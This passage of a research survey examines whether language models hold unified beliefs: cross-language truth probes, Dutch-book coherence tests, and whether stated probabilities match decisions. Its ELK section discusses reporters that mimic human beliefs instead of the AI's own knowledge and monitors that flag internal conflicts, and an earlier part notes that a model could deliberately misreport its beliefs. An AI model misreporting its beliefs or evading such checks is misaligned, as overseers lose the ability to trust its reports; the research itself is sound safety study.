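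The comparison doesn't test whether one probe works across languages, because the researchers trained a separate probe for each. The probes also learned from labelled examples, so they may have combined information that the model itself never combines. The 0.871 for Arabic is evidence that the activations contain information about truth, but not that Llama-3B had already classified the claims correctly.

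The researchers' method for correcting the answers, called RoSh, provides more direct evidence. It changes an activation a from another language as follows:

a′ = R(a − mean for that language) + mean for English

R is a rotation chosen to bring translations of the same claim as close together as possible. Suppose true English claims lie at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0), and the later layers use only the first number. If the same claims in Arabic lie at (0, 1) and (0, −1), the later layers can't distinguish them, even though the second number fully separates true from false. Rotating the Arabic points a quarter turn clockwise moves them to (1, 0) and (−1, 0), where the later layers can tell them apart.

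Ahmad and colleagues fitted the rotations on 750 claims, using truth labels only to choose which layers to change, and tested them on the other 750. The table gives the AUROC of the final answers for five of the models.

| Model | English | Other languages | Other languages with RoSh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 0.857 | 0.740 | 0.829 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.834 | 0.704 | 0.809 |
| Gemma-27B | 0.860 | 0.833 | 0.844 |
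| Qwen-32B | 0.885 | 0.879 | 0.889 |
| Llama-70B | 0.879 | 0.865 | 0.883 |

Llama-3B's score in Arabic rose from 0.523 to 0.841. Because the method applies the same rotation and shift to every claim in a language, it can't add the answer to a claim it wasn't fitted on. The information must already have been in the Arabic activations in a form the later layers used poorly. When the researchers paired claims with the wrong translations before fitting the rotation, the average AUROC fell to 0.621, well below the score for unmodified activations.

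In DeepSeek-67B, the RoSh rotation raised the score for Arabic only from 0.642 to 0.658, compared with 0.875 for English. The model may lack the facts when reading Arabic, or it may represent them in a way that no rotation can align with English.

### Truth probes trained in one language and used in another

Few studies have trained a truth probe on plain statements in one language and tested it on another. Bürger and colleagues trained a probe on English statements and tested it on German translations, and accuracy fell by only a few percentage points. They also found no significant new truth direction when they added German to their analysis. However, English and German are closely related, and both are common in training text.

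In *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested more distant languages, using questions with true or false premises. For example, "When did Google release ChatGPT?" has a false premise, and replacing "Google" with "OpenAI" makes it true. In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe trained on English questions was 89% accurate in English and 79% accurate in Khmer at the layer where probes transferred best. Transfer was worst in the early layers, peaked in the middle or upper-middle layers, and declined near the output.

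Much of the loss came from the probe's threshold. Xiao and colleagues substantially improved transfer by shifting all of a language's activations so that their average matched that of the probe's training language. This shift adds the same amount to every score from a linear probe, so where it restored accuracy, the probe's direction was already suitable and only its threshold was wrong. Fitting a more general linear map between each pair of languages removed nearly all of the remaining loss.

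Other studies use probes to detect errors in a model's own answers. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained a linear probe on Qwen3 8B's answers to French questions and applied it to other languages. The table compares its AUROC in each language with that of a probe trained on that language.

| Language | French-trained probe | Probe trained on that language |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.82 | 0.82 |
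| Spanish | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Polish | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| English | 0.70 | 0.78 |

The probe's score barely dropped in Spanish, which is closely related to French, but fell eight or nine points in Polish and English. It stayed well above chance in all three languages. However, the model may answer the same question differently in each language, so the comparison doesn't hold the answers fixed.

Detectors that combine other kinds of features transfer less consistently across languages. Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, trained a small neural network on changes between layers, attention patterns and output probabilities. When they trained it on English answers and tested it on Arabic ones, its AUROC was 0.78 for Phi-4-mini but 0.43 for Silma, although a detector trained on Arabic reached 0.79 for Silma. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026)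 also found that detectors trained on English performed much worse in other languages, but training on several languages together restored most of the performance.

*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026) reports the highest figures, with an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.99 for probes trained on Hindi or English and tested on text that mixes the two. But the labels record whether an answer matches the expected one for a given passage, not whether a claim about the world is true. Mistral's answers matched on fewer than 1% of Hindi and mixed-language questions, compared with 61% of English questions. With so few matches, the probes may have detected something about the form of the answers.

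The peak in the middle layers fits a common account, described by Kyriakou and colleagues, in which the layers nearest the input and output are more specific to each language and the middle layers represent meaning in a more shared form. Researchers disagree about whether that form is neutral or shaped mainly by English. The middle layers also encode which language the text is in. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) reports that probes identified the language with over 90% accuracy at every layer after the initial embedding. A truth direction can still work across languages if other directions encode the language of the text.

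Steering experiments provide evidence that models use some of this shared structure. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) found a direction for negation using English text and applied it in four languages. Adding it introduced negation in 48% to 100% of cases, and removing it cancelled negation in 77% to 99%, depending on the model and language. Negation is a different property from truth, but a model has to represent it correctly to judge whether a negated statement is true.

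### One store, separate stores or weak knowledge

If a model has one store of facts and its output fails in some languages, its middle layers should encode the same true-or-false judgments in every language. Correcting the output should then make its answers match across languages, even when they are wrong. RoSh provides some evidence for this, as do GPT-4o's mistakes, which persisted when the prompt language changed. Recall may also fail in some cases. Ahmad and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lu and colleagues, which found that some errors arise when the model recalls a fact and others when it converts the answer into the target language.

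Models in the RoSh experiment were also more likely to judge a claim correctly in another language if they judged it correctly in English. On average, they were right in the other language on 84.3% of the claims they judged correctly in English, compared with an overall accuracy of 72.7% outside English. But a model with a separate store of facts for each language could show the same pattern if some facts are common in every language's training text and others are rare in all of them.

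If a model stored facts separately for each language, some facts would be available in one language and missing in another, even from its activations. Facts associated with a particular country are a natural test of this. Kang and Kim (2025), in *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, gave models Korean exam questions in Korean and in English translation. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite answered 78.1% correctly in Korean and 67.6% in English. Telling it to think in Korean and answer in English raised its accuracy on the English versions only to 69.3%.

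This pattern suggests that some knowledge depends on the language in which the model learned it. But a model with one store of knowledge for all languages could produce the same result if it failed to connect the English spelling of a Korean name to the stored facts about that person. Machine translation may also have made some questions less clear. And the original language was not always better, since Llama and Mistral did better on Arabic questions after translation into English.

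A more decisive experiment would teach a model an invented fact in Korean only, then test its answers and a truth probe in English. If neither reflected the new fact, it would be more likely that the model stores facts separately for each language. If only the probe did, the problem would be in how the model produces its answers. Researchers could then correct the fact in one language and check whether it changed in the other too.

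If weak knowledge is the cause instead, answers should differ between languages mainly on questions where they already vary within one language, and averaging many samples should reduce the difference. Ahmad and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Piratla and colleagues that traced part of the gap between languages to this kind of variation and reduced the gap by combining answers. The RoSh experiment also fits this explanation, with gaps of 0.116 and 0.130 in the two smallest models but at most 0.040 in the other six. The researchers compared output scores without sampling any answers, so random choice can't have caused the gap, but weak knowledge could have by making the scores less reliable.

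Training a model to align its languages is harder to interpret than rotating its activations, because training can add information. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, measured how much more probable a claim becomes after a prompt describing factual statements than after one describing non-factual statements:

score = log P(claim | factual) − log P(claim | non-factual)

On translations of the same statements, this score had an average AUROC of 0.78 in English, 0.60 in Thai and 0.58 in Hindi across models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers then trained Qwen-3.5-4B to give Hindi claims the scores their English versions had received, without using Hindi truth labels. On new Hindi claims, the AUROC rose from 0.570 to 0.705, compared with 0.879 in English.

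The training data did not include the test claims, so the improvement suggests that the model already had some of the relevant knowledge but didn't use it well in Hindi. However, the researchers trained the model separately for each topic, and it may have learned general patterns about which statements in that topic tend to be true. The remaining gap could reflect missing knowledge or incomplete training.

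Manev tested whether English prompts could produce the answers that Gemma 3 12B usually gives in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. Asking the model to adopt the perspective of people who speak the language moved its answers towards those answers in eight of nine comparisons, and so did adding a steering direction to its activations. Manev concludes that the model's answers differ across languages at least partly because it selects differently among answers it already has. This is evidence against separate stores of knowledge that only one language can reach, at least for these facts. But in many cases both competing answers were correct, so the model could switch between them without changing whether it treated either as true. The steering directions also came from English questions that listed the competing answers, so they may have changed which answer the model favoured without affecting what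 it could recall.

Rotation could provide a clearer test if researchers looked at the claims a model gets wrong. Ahmad and colleagues measured agreement only on claims that the model judged correctly in English. If rotating Arabic activations also reproduced the model's confident English mistakes, the model would probably be using the same mistaken record for both languages, because a fixed rotation can't transfer individual errors from one language to the other.

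## Whether stated probabilities and actions fit one set of beliefs

Repeating a claim in another wording or language tests whether a model's verdict on that claim is stable. If the model has a single belief state, its verdicts on different claims should also be consistent with each other, as Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence standard requires, and its actions should match those verdicts. A model that assigns a 60% probability to rain should assign 40% to no rain, and it should be more likely to cancel a picnic than if it assigned 10% to rain.

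### Dutch books

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to rain and 0.5 to no rain. If it treats these as fair prices, it will pay $0.60 for a bet that returns $1 if it rains, and $0.50 for a bet that returns $1 if it doesn't. A bettor who sells it both bets collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whether or not it rains, so the model is certain to lose $0.10. A set of bets that guarantees a loss like this is called a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent, meaning that no single probability distribution could have produced them all.

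Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used this theorem to test 15 models. They chose 100 pairs of a stock and a date, and showed each model the stock's previous 60 daily returns, scaled by their standard deviation. They divided the next day's return into four ranges, separated at −1, 0 and 1. These ranges and their combinations make 14 events, such as "between −1 and 1". They asked each question in a fresh session so the model couldn't see its other answers.

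Their measure of incoherence is the largest profit a bettor could guarantee for each unit staked:

profit = max over stakes b of [min over outcomes of Σ bᵢ(eᵢ − pᵢ)], where Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives to event i, and eᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The stake bᵢ is negative for a bet against the event. In the rain example, staking 0.5 against each event guarantees a profit of 0.05. The measure also equals the distance from the model's probabilities to the nearest coherent ones, where distance is the largest change to any single probability. The nearest coherent forecasts for rain and no rain are 0.55 and 0.45, each 0.05 from the original forecast.

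In one set of answers, the model assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two probabilities add up to only 0.7833, so a bettor who stakes a third of a unit on each event can guarantee a profit of about 0.011 units.

Average profit across the 15 models ranged from 0.0021 for the open model GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Rounding could account for at most 0.00005. The models differed much less in accuracy, but the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

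A model's stated probabilities can be coherent without being accurate or even reflecting much of a belief. A model that was certain every stock would rise by exactly 150% would be coherent. So would a model that reported the share of the past 60 returns in each range, because shares of the same total always add up.

### How the form of the question matters

Andrews and Sarkar then varied their questions to GPT-OSS-120B. Its forecasts became more coherent when they listed how many past returns had fallen in each range, but less coherent when they told the model to count the returns itself and then apply judgment. Adding a news headline about the company also made the forecasts less coherent, as did asking about combinations of events on two days or for two stocks.

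Irrelevant remarks could increase incoherence tenfold. Some of the largest increases came after the user expressed optimism or mentioned a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%, but even a remark about having had coffee had an effect. A suggested number could increase incoherence by pulling every answer towards it. If the model would otherwise give 0.3 to an event and 0.7 to its opposite, a pull towards 0.7 might produce 0.4 and 0.7, which add up to 1.1 instead of 1.

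Randomness explains little of the incoherence in GPT-OSS-120B. The model gave the same answer in all five runs for 95% of questions, and averaging the five answers reduced the guaranteed profit only modestly. When the researchers asked about all 14 events at once, incoherence fell to about the level that rounding would produce.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar contrast with questions about future events, such as whether a film's review score would reach 95%. They tested three models on 30 groups of related questions. When they asked each question in its own chat, they could construct Dutch books in more than half the groups for almost every combination of model and probability rule. When they asked the questions in a single conversation, they could do so in 10% of the groups for Gemini 2.5 Pro and in one of the 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

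Filbry and colleagues suggest that the models have no persistent common representation across conversations. The results fit that explanation but don't establish it, because a model could form the same internal estimate in every conversation and distort it differently when answering each question. Coherence within a conversation is also weak evidence of a common belief, because a model that sees it has already given an event a probability of 0.6 can subtract that from 1 to get the probability that the event won't happen. The count treats a mismatch of one percentage point the same as one of 40.

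Forecasts may be a poor guide to how models store facts. A model has to estimate tomorrow's stock return from the numbers in the prompt, but it may recall the capital of France. Incoherent forecasts could therefore come from inconsistent calculations, even in a model with one consistent store of facts.

### One belief inferred from many responses

Smolin and Wilder use a looser test that allows each kind of question to distort the model's belief in its own way. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. The models judged whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produces the higher average result.

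For each case, the model received three prompts about how likely the event was and 13 that called for a decision. Many of the decision prompts posed the same problem in different terms. One might give the instruction to screen a patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%. Another might describe a missed case as twice as bad as a needless screening, and a third might offer a bet that wins two points or loses one. All three imply the same threshold of one in three.

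The researchers assume that one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 responses to a case. For a yes/no decision, they fit

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z

where the log-odds of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). They estimate α and β separately for each question, with β above zero so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. On new cases, they infer z from some of the responses and use it to predict the others.

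If z is 0.6, the odds are 1.5 to 1. With α = 0 and β = 2, the odds of "yes" are 1.5² = 2.25 to 1, so the model answers "yes" 69% of the time. If the same decision is framed as a bet and α is −1.39, the odds fall to about 0.56 to 1, and the model answers "yes" 36% of the time. The belief is the same in both cases, but with the bet framing, "yes" is the more likely answer only when z is above two-thirds.

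For the most capable models, z ranked held-out responses correctly in about 80% to 95% of comparisons. A second hidden number added almost nothing. Smolin and Wilder also tested how much of this performance they could get from a single stated probability:

share = (score using the stated probability − 0.5) / (score using all the other responses − 0.5)

If the stated probability alone gave a score of 0.87 and all the other responses together gave 0.90, subtracting 0.5 from each would give a share of 0.37/0.40, or about 93%. The share was over 90% for the best models, because their stated probabilities ranked the cases in nearly the same order as their other responses did. Weak models did much worse. Their stated probabilities summarized z less well, and z predicted their decisions less well. Their thresholds also depended more on the framing, and they often accepted a bet only at a higher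 level of belief than they required for an equivalent decision. These framing effects largely disappeared in the strongest models.

The result supports the idea that a model's different responses to one case come from a common estimate. But the 16 prompts all concern a single unknown event, so unlike the Dutch book experiments, they don't test whether a model's beliefs about several related events fit together.

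The estimate can also change while the model reasons. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about a case, then sampled five probabilities after each. Typically, about half the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. The same model, given the same evidence, can therefore reach different degrees of belief in different conversations.

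### Decisions that contain extra information

If a model's stated probability fully captures what it believes about a patient, then knowing its decision as well should not help predict whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model states a 30% chance of disease for two groups of patients, but diagnoses the disease more often in the group that turns out to have it. Its decisions must then use information that is missing from the stated probability.

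Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested whether models' stated probabilities and decisions fit one set of beliefs. They used four medical tasks and asked GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout for probabilities and decisions in separate contexts. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decision contained information about the patient's condition that the stated probability did not, though often only a little. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the average error in predicting the condition by 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama.

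Some of the extra information in the decisions could come from imprecise reporting. A model might state 30% for two patients when its internal estimates are 27% for one and 33% for the other, and still make different decisions for them. The stated probability would then be a less precise report of the same belief that drives the decisions.

The researchers also checked whether decisions moved steadily in one direction as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly didn't in one, Llama's decisions about children with a fever. The results for the other six were consistent with a relationship that was flat in places. This test can be done without knowing how the model weighs a missed diagnosis against a false alarm.

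A model can pass these tests and still have incoherent probabilities. If 30% of patients have a risk factor, and a disease affects 50% of them and 10% of everyone else, the overall probability of disease should be 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22. The models often broke this rule, and those whose decisions best matched their stated probabilities did not consistently follow it more closely. Yamin and colleagues point out that a sophisticated model could pass their tests while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

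Smaller models can contradict themselves within a single response. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), six models with up to 12 billion parameters gave a probability and then chose whether to act. The cheaper choice on average is to act whenever the probability is at least

threshold = cost of acting needlessly / (cost of acting needlessly + cost of failing to act)

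For example, if the penalty is 100 for supporting a student unnecessarily and 1,000 for failing to prevent a dropout, the model should intervene when the probability of dropping out is at least 100/1,100, or about 9%.

When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had given, and larger models were hardly better. Mentioning costs in the prompt also changed their probabilities by about 0.16 to 0.24, after allowing for random variation, although costs are no evidence about whether a student will drop out. Asking for written reasoning reduced the contradictions to between 5% and 8% in three of the models. This suggests that many of the bad decisions came from failing to apply the costs rather than from a second belief about the student.

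### Coherence across several probes

Researchers can also look for coherence in a model's activations, as contrast-consistent search does for a claim and its negation. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) proposes extending that method to several probes, which could read different layers, and to several phrasings and several related events. For example, the probabilities of "warm and rainy" and "cold and rainy" should add up to the probability of "rainy".

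One version of their measure takes the probes' readings q and finds the closest coherent probabilities p:

incoherence = min over coherent p of Σ 2(pᵢ − qᵢ)²

If the readings are 0.6 for rain and 0.5 for no rain, the closest coherent pair is again 0.55 and 0.45, so the incoherence is 2 × (0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.01. The corrected pair is also a better forecast in either case, because the total squared error falls from 0.41 to 0.405 if it rains and from 0.61 to 0.605 if it doesn't.

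Hess and Levine suggest that any beliefs a model has may come from many internal rules of thumb that sometimes conflict. Different probes might detect different rules. If every probe gives a coin a 50% chance of landing heads, the model has a coherent but uncertain belief. If the probes' readings are far from any coherent set of probabilities, the model may have no belief about those claims, or the probes may have missed the relevant rules.

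This proposal separates the content of a belief from how the model encodes it. Probes at different layers can use different directions and still agree on every claim, so a model could score well without a shared readout. Including more events also rules out some false positives, such as the detector for the word "not" that contrast-consistent search found in LLaMA 30b. That detector would fail the addition rule because it would give all three rain claims nearly the same high score. A probe that tracks what most people believe could still pass. Training also pushes the probes towards coherence, so low incoherence is informative only when measured on claims they weren't trained on.

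### Whether next-word predictors must be incoherent

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Goldstein argues that some incoherence follows from how language models produce answers. When asked for a probability, a model outputs the most likely *answer*, or samples one, and this can differ from the best estimate of how likely the event is.

In his example, A and B can't both happen, and the model divides its confidence between three coherent sets of probabilities.

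| Possible set of probabilities | Model's confidence in it | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| P2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| P3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

The model answers 30% for A and 40% for B, because P1 has the most support in both cases. But P2 and P3 both give "A or B" a probability of 30%, and their combined confidence is 0.6, so the model answers 30% for "A or B". If each bet pays $100, the model will buy the bets on A and B for $30 and $40 and sell the bet on "A or B" for $30, losing $40 whatever happens. A person with the same uncertainty could average the three sets and answer 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B", which are coherent.

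The argument assumes that the probabilities of the model's possible answers respect the logical relations between questions, and that the model is uncertain enough about which answer to give. Goldstein thinks training favours both conditions, because human text is mostly logical and varied, and a good predictor should reflect that. He accepts that a model could avoid the problem within one conversation, where its previous answers are part of its input, and suggests that each conversation might have its own coherent agent.

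Even if both assumptions hold, the model could still be approximately coherent. Suppose the candidate sets never differ by more than one percentage point on any event. Then any answers the model gives will be within one point of P1, which is coherent. By Andrews and Sarkar's measure, a bettor could then guarantee at most 0.01 for each unit staked. In Goldstein's example, the sets differ by up to 40 points, and the guaranteed profit is 0.13. His argument shows that perfect coherence is unlikely, but the size of the failure depends on how much the candidate answers differ, which he leaves open.

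GPT-OSS-120B's repeatable answers also suggest that his mechanism isn't the main source of its incoherence. If a model divided its confidence as in the table, it would rarely give the same answer five times in a row when sampling at random. A model that reasons before answering can do the averaging in its written reasoning, which leaves little uncertainty about which number to output. It can still be incoherent if it reasons differently about each event.

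Hofweber and colleagues measure a model's degree of belief by comparing the probabilities it gives to affirmative and negative answers. If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, the degree of belief is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Goldstein accepts that such numbers might be coherent. His remaining objection is that they aren't beliefs, because beliefs combine with desires to cause actions and these numbers only determine which words are likely. This objection is harder to maintain for the strongest models Smolin and Wilder tested, because their decision thresholds moved roughly as they should when the prompt changed the stakes.

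### Whether capability brings coherence

A model can be open to frequent Dutch books even if a single number predicts most of its responses. A model that overstated every probability by ten points might give 0.7 to rain and 0.5 to no rain, so a bettor could guarantee a profit against it. But its stated probabilities would still rank cases correctly, and Smolin and Wilder's method would largely account for the constant error. Filbry and colleagues found a similar pattern when models had to identify invented proteins from measurements. Without reasoning, newer models often picked the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability.

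More capable models generally do better on both tests. Smolin and Wilder found that z became more predictive as general capability rose, and *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites earlier evidence that larger models break logical and probabilistic rules less often. But GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts were more coherent than those of newer and stronger models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model used its provider's default reasoning setting, so the ranking may partly reflect how much each one reasoned.

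Reasoning seems to account for much of the improvement. On the simpler version of the protein task, the newer models in Filbry and colleagues' study updated their probabilities almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires once they could reason, and their remaining errors were mostly in arithmetic. Training can also help. When Yamin, Fernandes and their co-authors fine-tuned small models to keep their original probability and choose the matching action, both kinds of error fell, although the models still struggled when the costs were presented in unfamiliar ways.

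A model that calculates well can give coherent answers whether it stores a single estimate or works the estimate out again in each conversation, so outputs alone can't show which it does. Researchers could instead steer a model along a truth direction and check whether its stated probabilities, bets and other decisions about a claim change together, and whether the same direction has that effect in separate conversations.

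## How much unity eliciting latent knowledge needs

A model whose beliefs vary with the question or the role it plays could still have knowledge worth eliciting. Whether a method can read that knowledge depends on which kinds of unity it relies on. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", which posed the ELK problem, uses a perfectly unified AI only as a test case.

### The Bayes net as a test case

For most of their report, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the AI guarding the diamond reasons with a Bayes net, a graph in which each node stands for a fact, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and arrows show which facts affect the probabilities of others. Given a plan and the first part of the video, the AI works out the probabilities of all the other nodes together and uses them to predict the rest of the video. So for any one input, it has a single probability for each fact, and these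 probabilities are consistent with one another.

They don't expect real systems to work this way. A trained model will probably mix rules of thumb, deduction and learning that happens while it runs, and it may use different kinds of models for different situations. They start with the Bayes net because they do research as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train an honest reporter, and the breaker looks for a possible case, however unlikely, where it fails. They set this standard because a method that works on human-level AI might stop working soon afterwards, before anyone could replace it.

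This is a good reason to reject a method that fails on a Bayes net, but success there would be little evidence that the method works on a model with two conflicting records of where the diamond is. Christiano and his co-authors accept this, and say that if they solved the simple cases they would move on to messier ones, probably with experiments.

They also argue that messiness is unlikely to make honest reporting easier. A messy AI would probably still do something like Bayes-net inference among other things, so a reporter would have to handle that part too. But messiness could help in some cases. Suppose one part of a model tracks objects, another predicts what cameras will show, and a thief's trick causes errors in only one of them. A monitor could raise an alarm whenever the two parts conflict about the diamond. A perfectly unified model would have no such conflicts, so this method would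 fail the test case even though it is useful on a patchwork model.

In a footnote, they concede that messiness may at least delay the problems. To give an oversimplified example, a method that fails on Bayes nets with more than a billion parameters might keep working on a messy AI until it had a trillion, because most of the messy AI's parameters wouldn't belong to one big model.

A more basic difficulty is that honesty is hard to define for a divided model. If two parts of an AI disagree about the diamond, it may be unclear what counts as an honest report. Christiano and his co-authors avoid this problem by counting only clear failures, in which the AI's answer unambiguously contradicts what it knows. Such failures are enough to show that a method is inadequate, but they don't settle what a good reporter should do when the model is divided.

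### Models inside models

The report's appendix on learned optimisers describes how an AI could end up with several bodies of knowledge. After identifying the objects in a scene, the AI might train a small special-purpose model to simulate them faster. That inner model could contain knowledge that the rest of the AI lacks. An honest reporter would need to build an inner reporter to read it, and the inner reporter could fail in the familiar way, by learning to report what a person would believe.

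An AI might also use an inner model to decide which calculations to run on an internal scratchpad. Some of its knowledge would then be in that model and some in the calculations. Christiano and his co-authors expect a realistic AI to contain many such models in a "complicated and fuzzy mess". They see no particular reason this would make ELK impossible, but their ideas for handling it are tentative. They couldn't say whether the Bayes net captures 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

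Proposals for eliciting latent knowledge differ in how unified they need an AI's representation of truth to be. One is to train a separate reporter for each kind of question, or even for a single question, such as which places contain diamonds. That reporter could still work if the AI recorded facts about people in a different format.

Another proposal is to compare a reporter's answers across many inputs. Suppose two plans involve nearly the same actions and footage, but a person could spot the tampering in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that one is probably simulating a person. This check works only if the AI's own verdicts are consistent across similar inputs. Otherwise an honest reporter would look inconsistent too, and training would penalise it. Christiano and his co-authors also suspect that a dishonest reporter could always find some false story that passes the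 checks, though they consider their argument for this far from conclusive.

### Whose belief the reporter reads

A reporter might find a clear record inside the AI and still report something the AI doesn't believe. To protect the diamond, the AI may keep track of what the thief thinks is happening, what a guard thinks, and what another advanced AI with the same sensors would conclude. The other AI's conclusions would almost always match the first AI's, so a reporter trained on labelled examples might learn to report the wrong ones. This problem would arise even in a perfectly coherent AI, because it too would have to model other minds.

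A similar problem arises if several sub-agents together determine the AI's view. Suppose three sub-agents vote on whether the diamond is safe, and the AI acts on the majority. If one of them sided with the majority in all 1,000 training cases, a reporter that read only that sub-agent would get a perfect training score, but its reports would be wrong whenever the other two outvoted it. A reporter that read all three could still combine their votes by a wrong rule that happened to fit the training cases.

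The AI may also effectively know some things without representing them explicitly. It might represent that a guard has been awake for 40 hours and has stopped moving, without representing that he is asleep. A reporter has to make some inferences of this kind, but it could go too far and fill gaps with claims that only sound plausible.

One way to identify the AI's own belief is to look at what each representation affects. Christiano and his co-authors list several signs that an AI knows the answer to a question, including that some feature of its computation reliably tracks the fact, that this tracking helps the AI perform well, and that the feature is doing so on the input in question. A record of the guard's opinion should mainly affect predictions about the guard, while the AI's own record of the diamond should affect predictions about anything the diamond touches. Researchers could test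 this by altering each record and seeing which predictions change. The test would work less well on the simulated AI with the same sensors, because the real AI might use the simulated one's conclusions as a shortcut.

### Whether a language model has anyone to question

A more radical objection is that a language model may not be a single agent whose knowledge ELK could elicit. A base model imitates many writers and has no opinions of its own, and even after post-training, an unusual prompt may bring out a character other than the usual assistant.

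However, predicting what people write often requires tracking facts that they don't know. Suppose that in a story Anna leaves her keys in a drawer, and her brother moves them while she is out. A model has to track what Anna believes to predict that she will open the drawer, and where the keys are to predict that she will find it empty. Keeping one account of the facts and storing each character's errors as differences from it is probably simpler than keeping a separate account for every character. A base model could therefore represent truth separately from anyone's opinion, without being an agent.

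The argument is about what would be efficient, and it covers only the facts within one story. It doesn't show that a model uses the same account of the facts to predict a physicist and a flat-earther discussing the real world. The experiments on personas are more direct evidence on that question, and their results are mixed. But the argument suggests that ELK in a base model should have a different target, the account of the facts that the network uses to predict every speaker.

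*LLMs Don't Have a Coherent Model of the World*, an essay on an online forum, disputes that a language model has a single account of the world. It argues that language models contain many implicit models of the world and switch between them without warning as the context changes. People also switch between models. For example, a biologist thinking about a hormone will usually rely on rules about its effects and ignore the underlying chemistry. But people generally pick the model that suits the question, and the essay argues that language models often don't. One of its examples is a language model that invents a journal article because a citation seems to belong at that point in the text.

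A commenter replied that GPT-3.5 seems to separate fiction from reality. When asked about a bludger, a flying ball in the Harry Potter books, it described the ball as part of that fictional universe. The commenter blamed invented facts mainly on training that rewards a model for attempting an answer. The essay's author answered that language models do have world models, but that these are "a bunch of fragments".

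Invented citations are weak evidence that a model's knowledge is fragmented, since a model with one store of facts could also make something up when it has to keep writing. GPT-4o's factual mistakes are better evidence, because they survived rewording but often changed under substantially different prompts. A reporter could still succeed on a fragmented model if it read the fragment in use at the time.

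### A belief that lasts for one context

For many purposes, ELK may not need a belief that stays the same across contexts. The diamond's owners want to know what will happen if the AI carries out a particular plan, so they need the judgment the AI uses when it predicts that plan's result. It doesn't matter if the AI would judge differently in French or while playing a burglar. Most of the signs of knowledge that Christiano and his co-authors list fit this reading, because they concern what an AI knows given one input.

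A reporter that reads one context at a time would still need the AI to encode its verdicts the same way across contexts, though it would not need the AI to have a single belief state. People can label only the simple cases, so the reporter has to learn from those how to read the complicated ones. If the AI encoded "the diamond is gone" differently in simple and complicated cases, the reporter could fail even if the AI's verdicts were consistent.

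It also won't suit every purpose. An overseer might want to find out whether a model has information about a security flaw in some software. The model may represent the flaw only when a prompt leads it to process that part of the code, so a reading from any other context would miss it. Even within one context, the reporter has to distinguish the AI's judgment from its models of the thief and the guard.

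### Contrast-consistent search

Some researchers have tried to identify a model's beliefs by their consistency. The best-known attempt is contrast-consistent search (CCS), the label-free method that mostly detected the word "not" in LLaMA 30b. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) reasoned that a claim and its negation must have opposite truth values, and that few other features of a text follow this pattern.

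The method turns each question into two texts. "Are cats mammals?" becomes one text that ends in "Yes" and another that ends in "No". The researchers record an activation for each text. They then subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" texts and the average "No" activation from all the "No" texts, so that a probe can't succeed just by noticing the last word. Finally, they train a linear probe that gives each text a probability of being true, by minimising the average over all questions of

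loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

Here p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ is the probability for the "No" text. The first term is zero when the two add up to 1. The second term, which is small when at least one is close to zero, stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
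| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

To answer a question, the method averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. In the first row this gives (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, so the answer is "Yes". The second row has the same loss and gives the opposite answer. The loss therefore doesn't show which end of the direction means "true", so the researchers measured accuracy both ways and kept the higher score.

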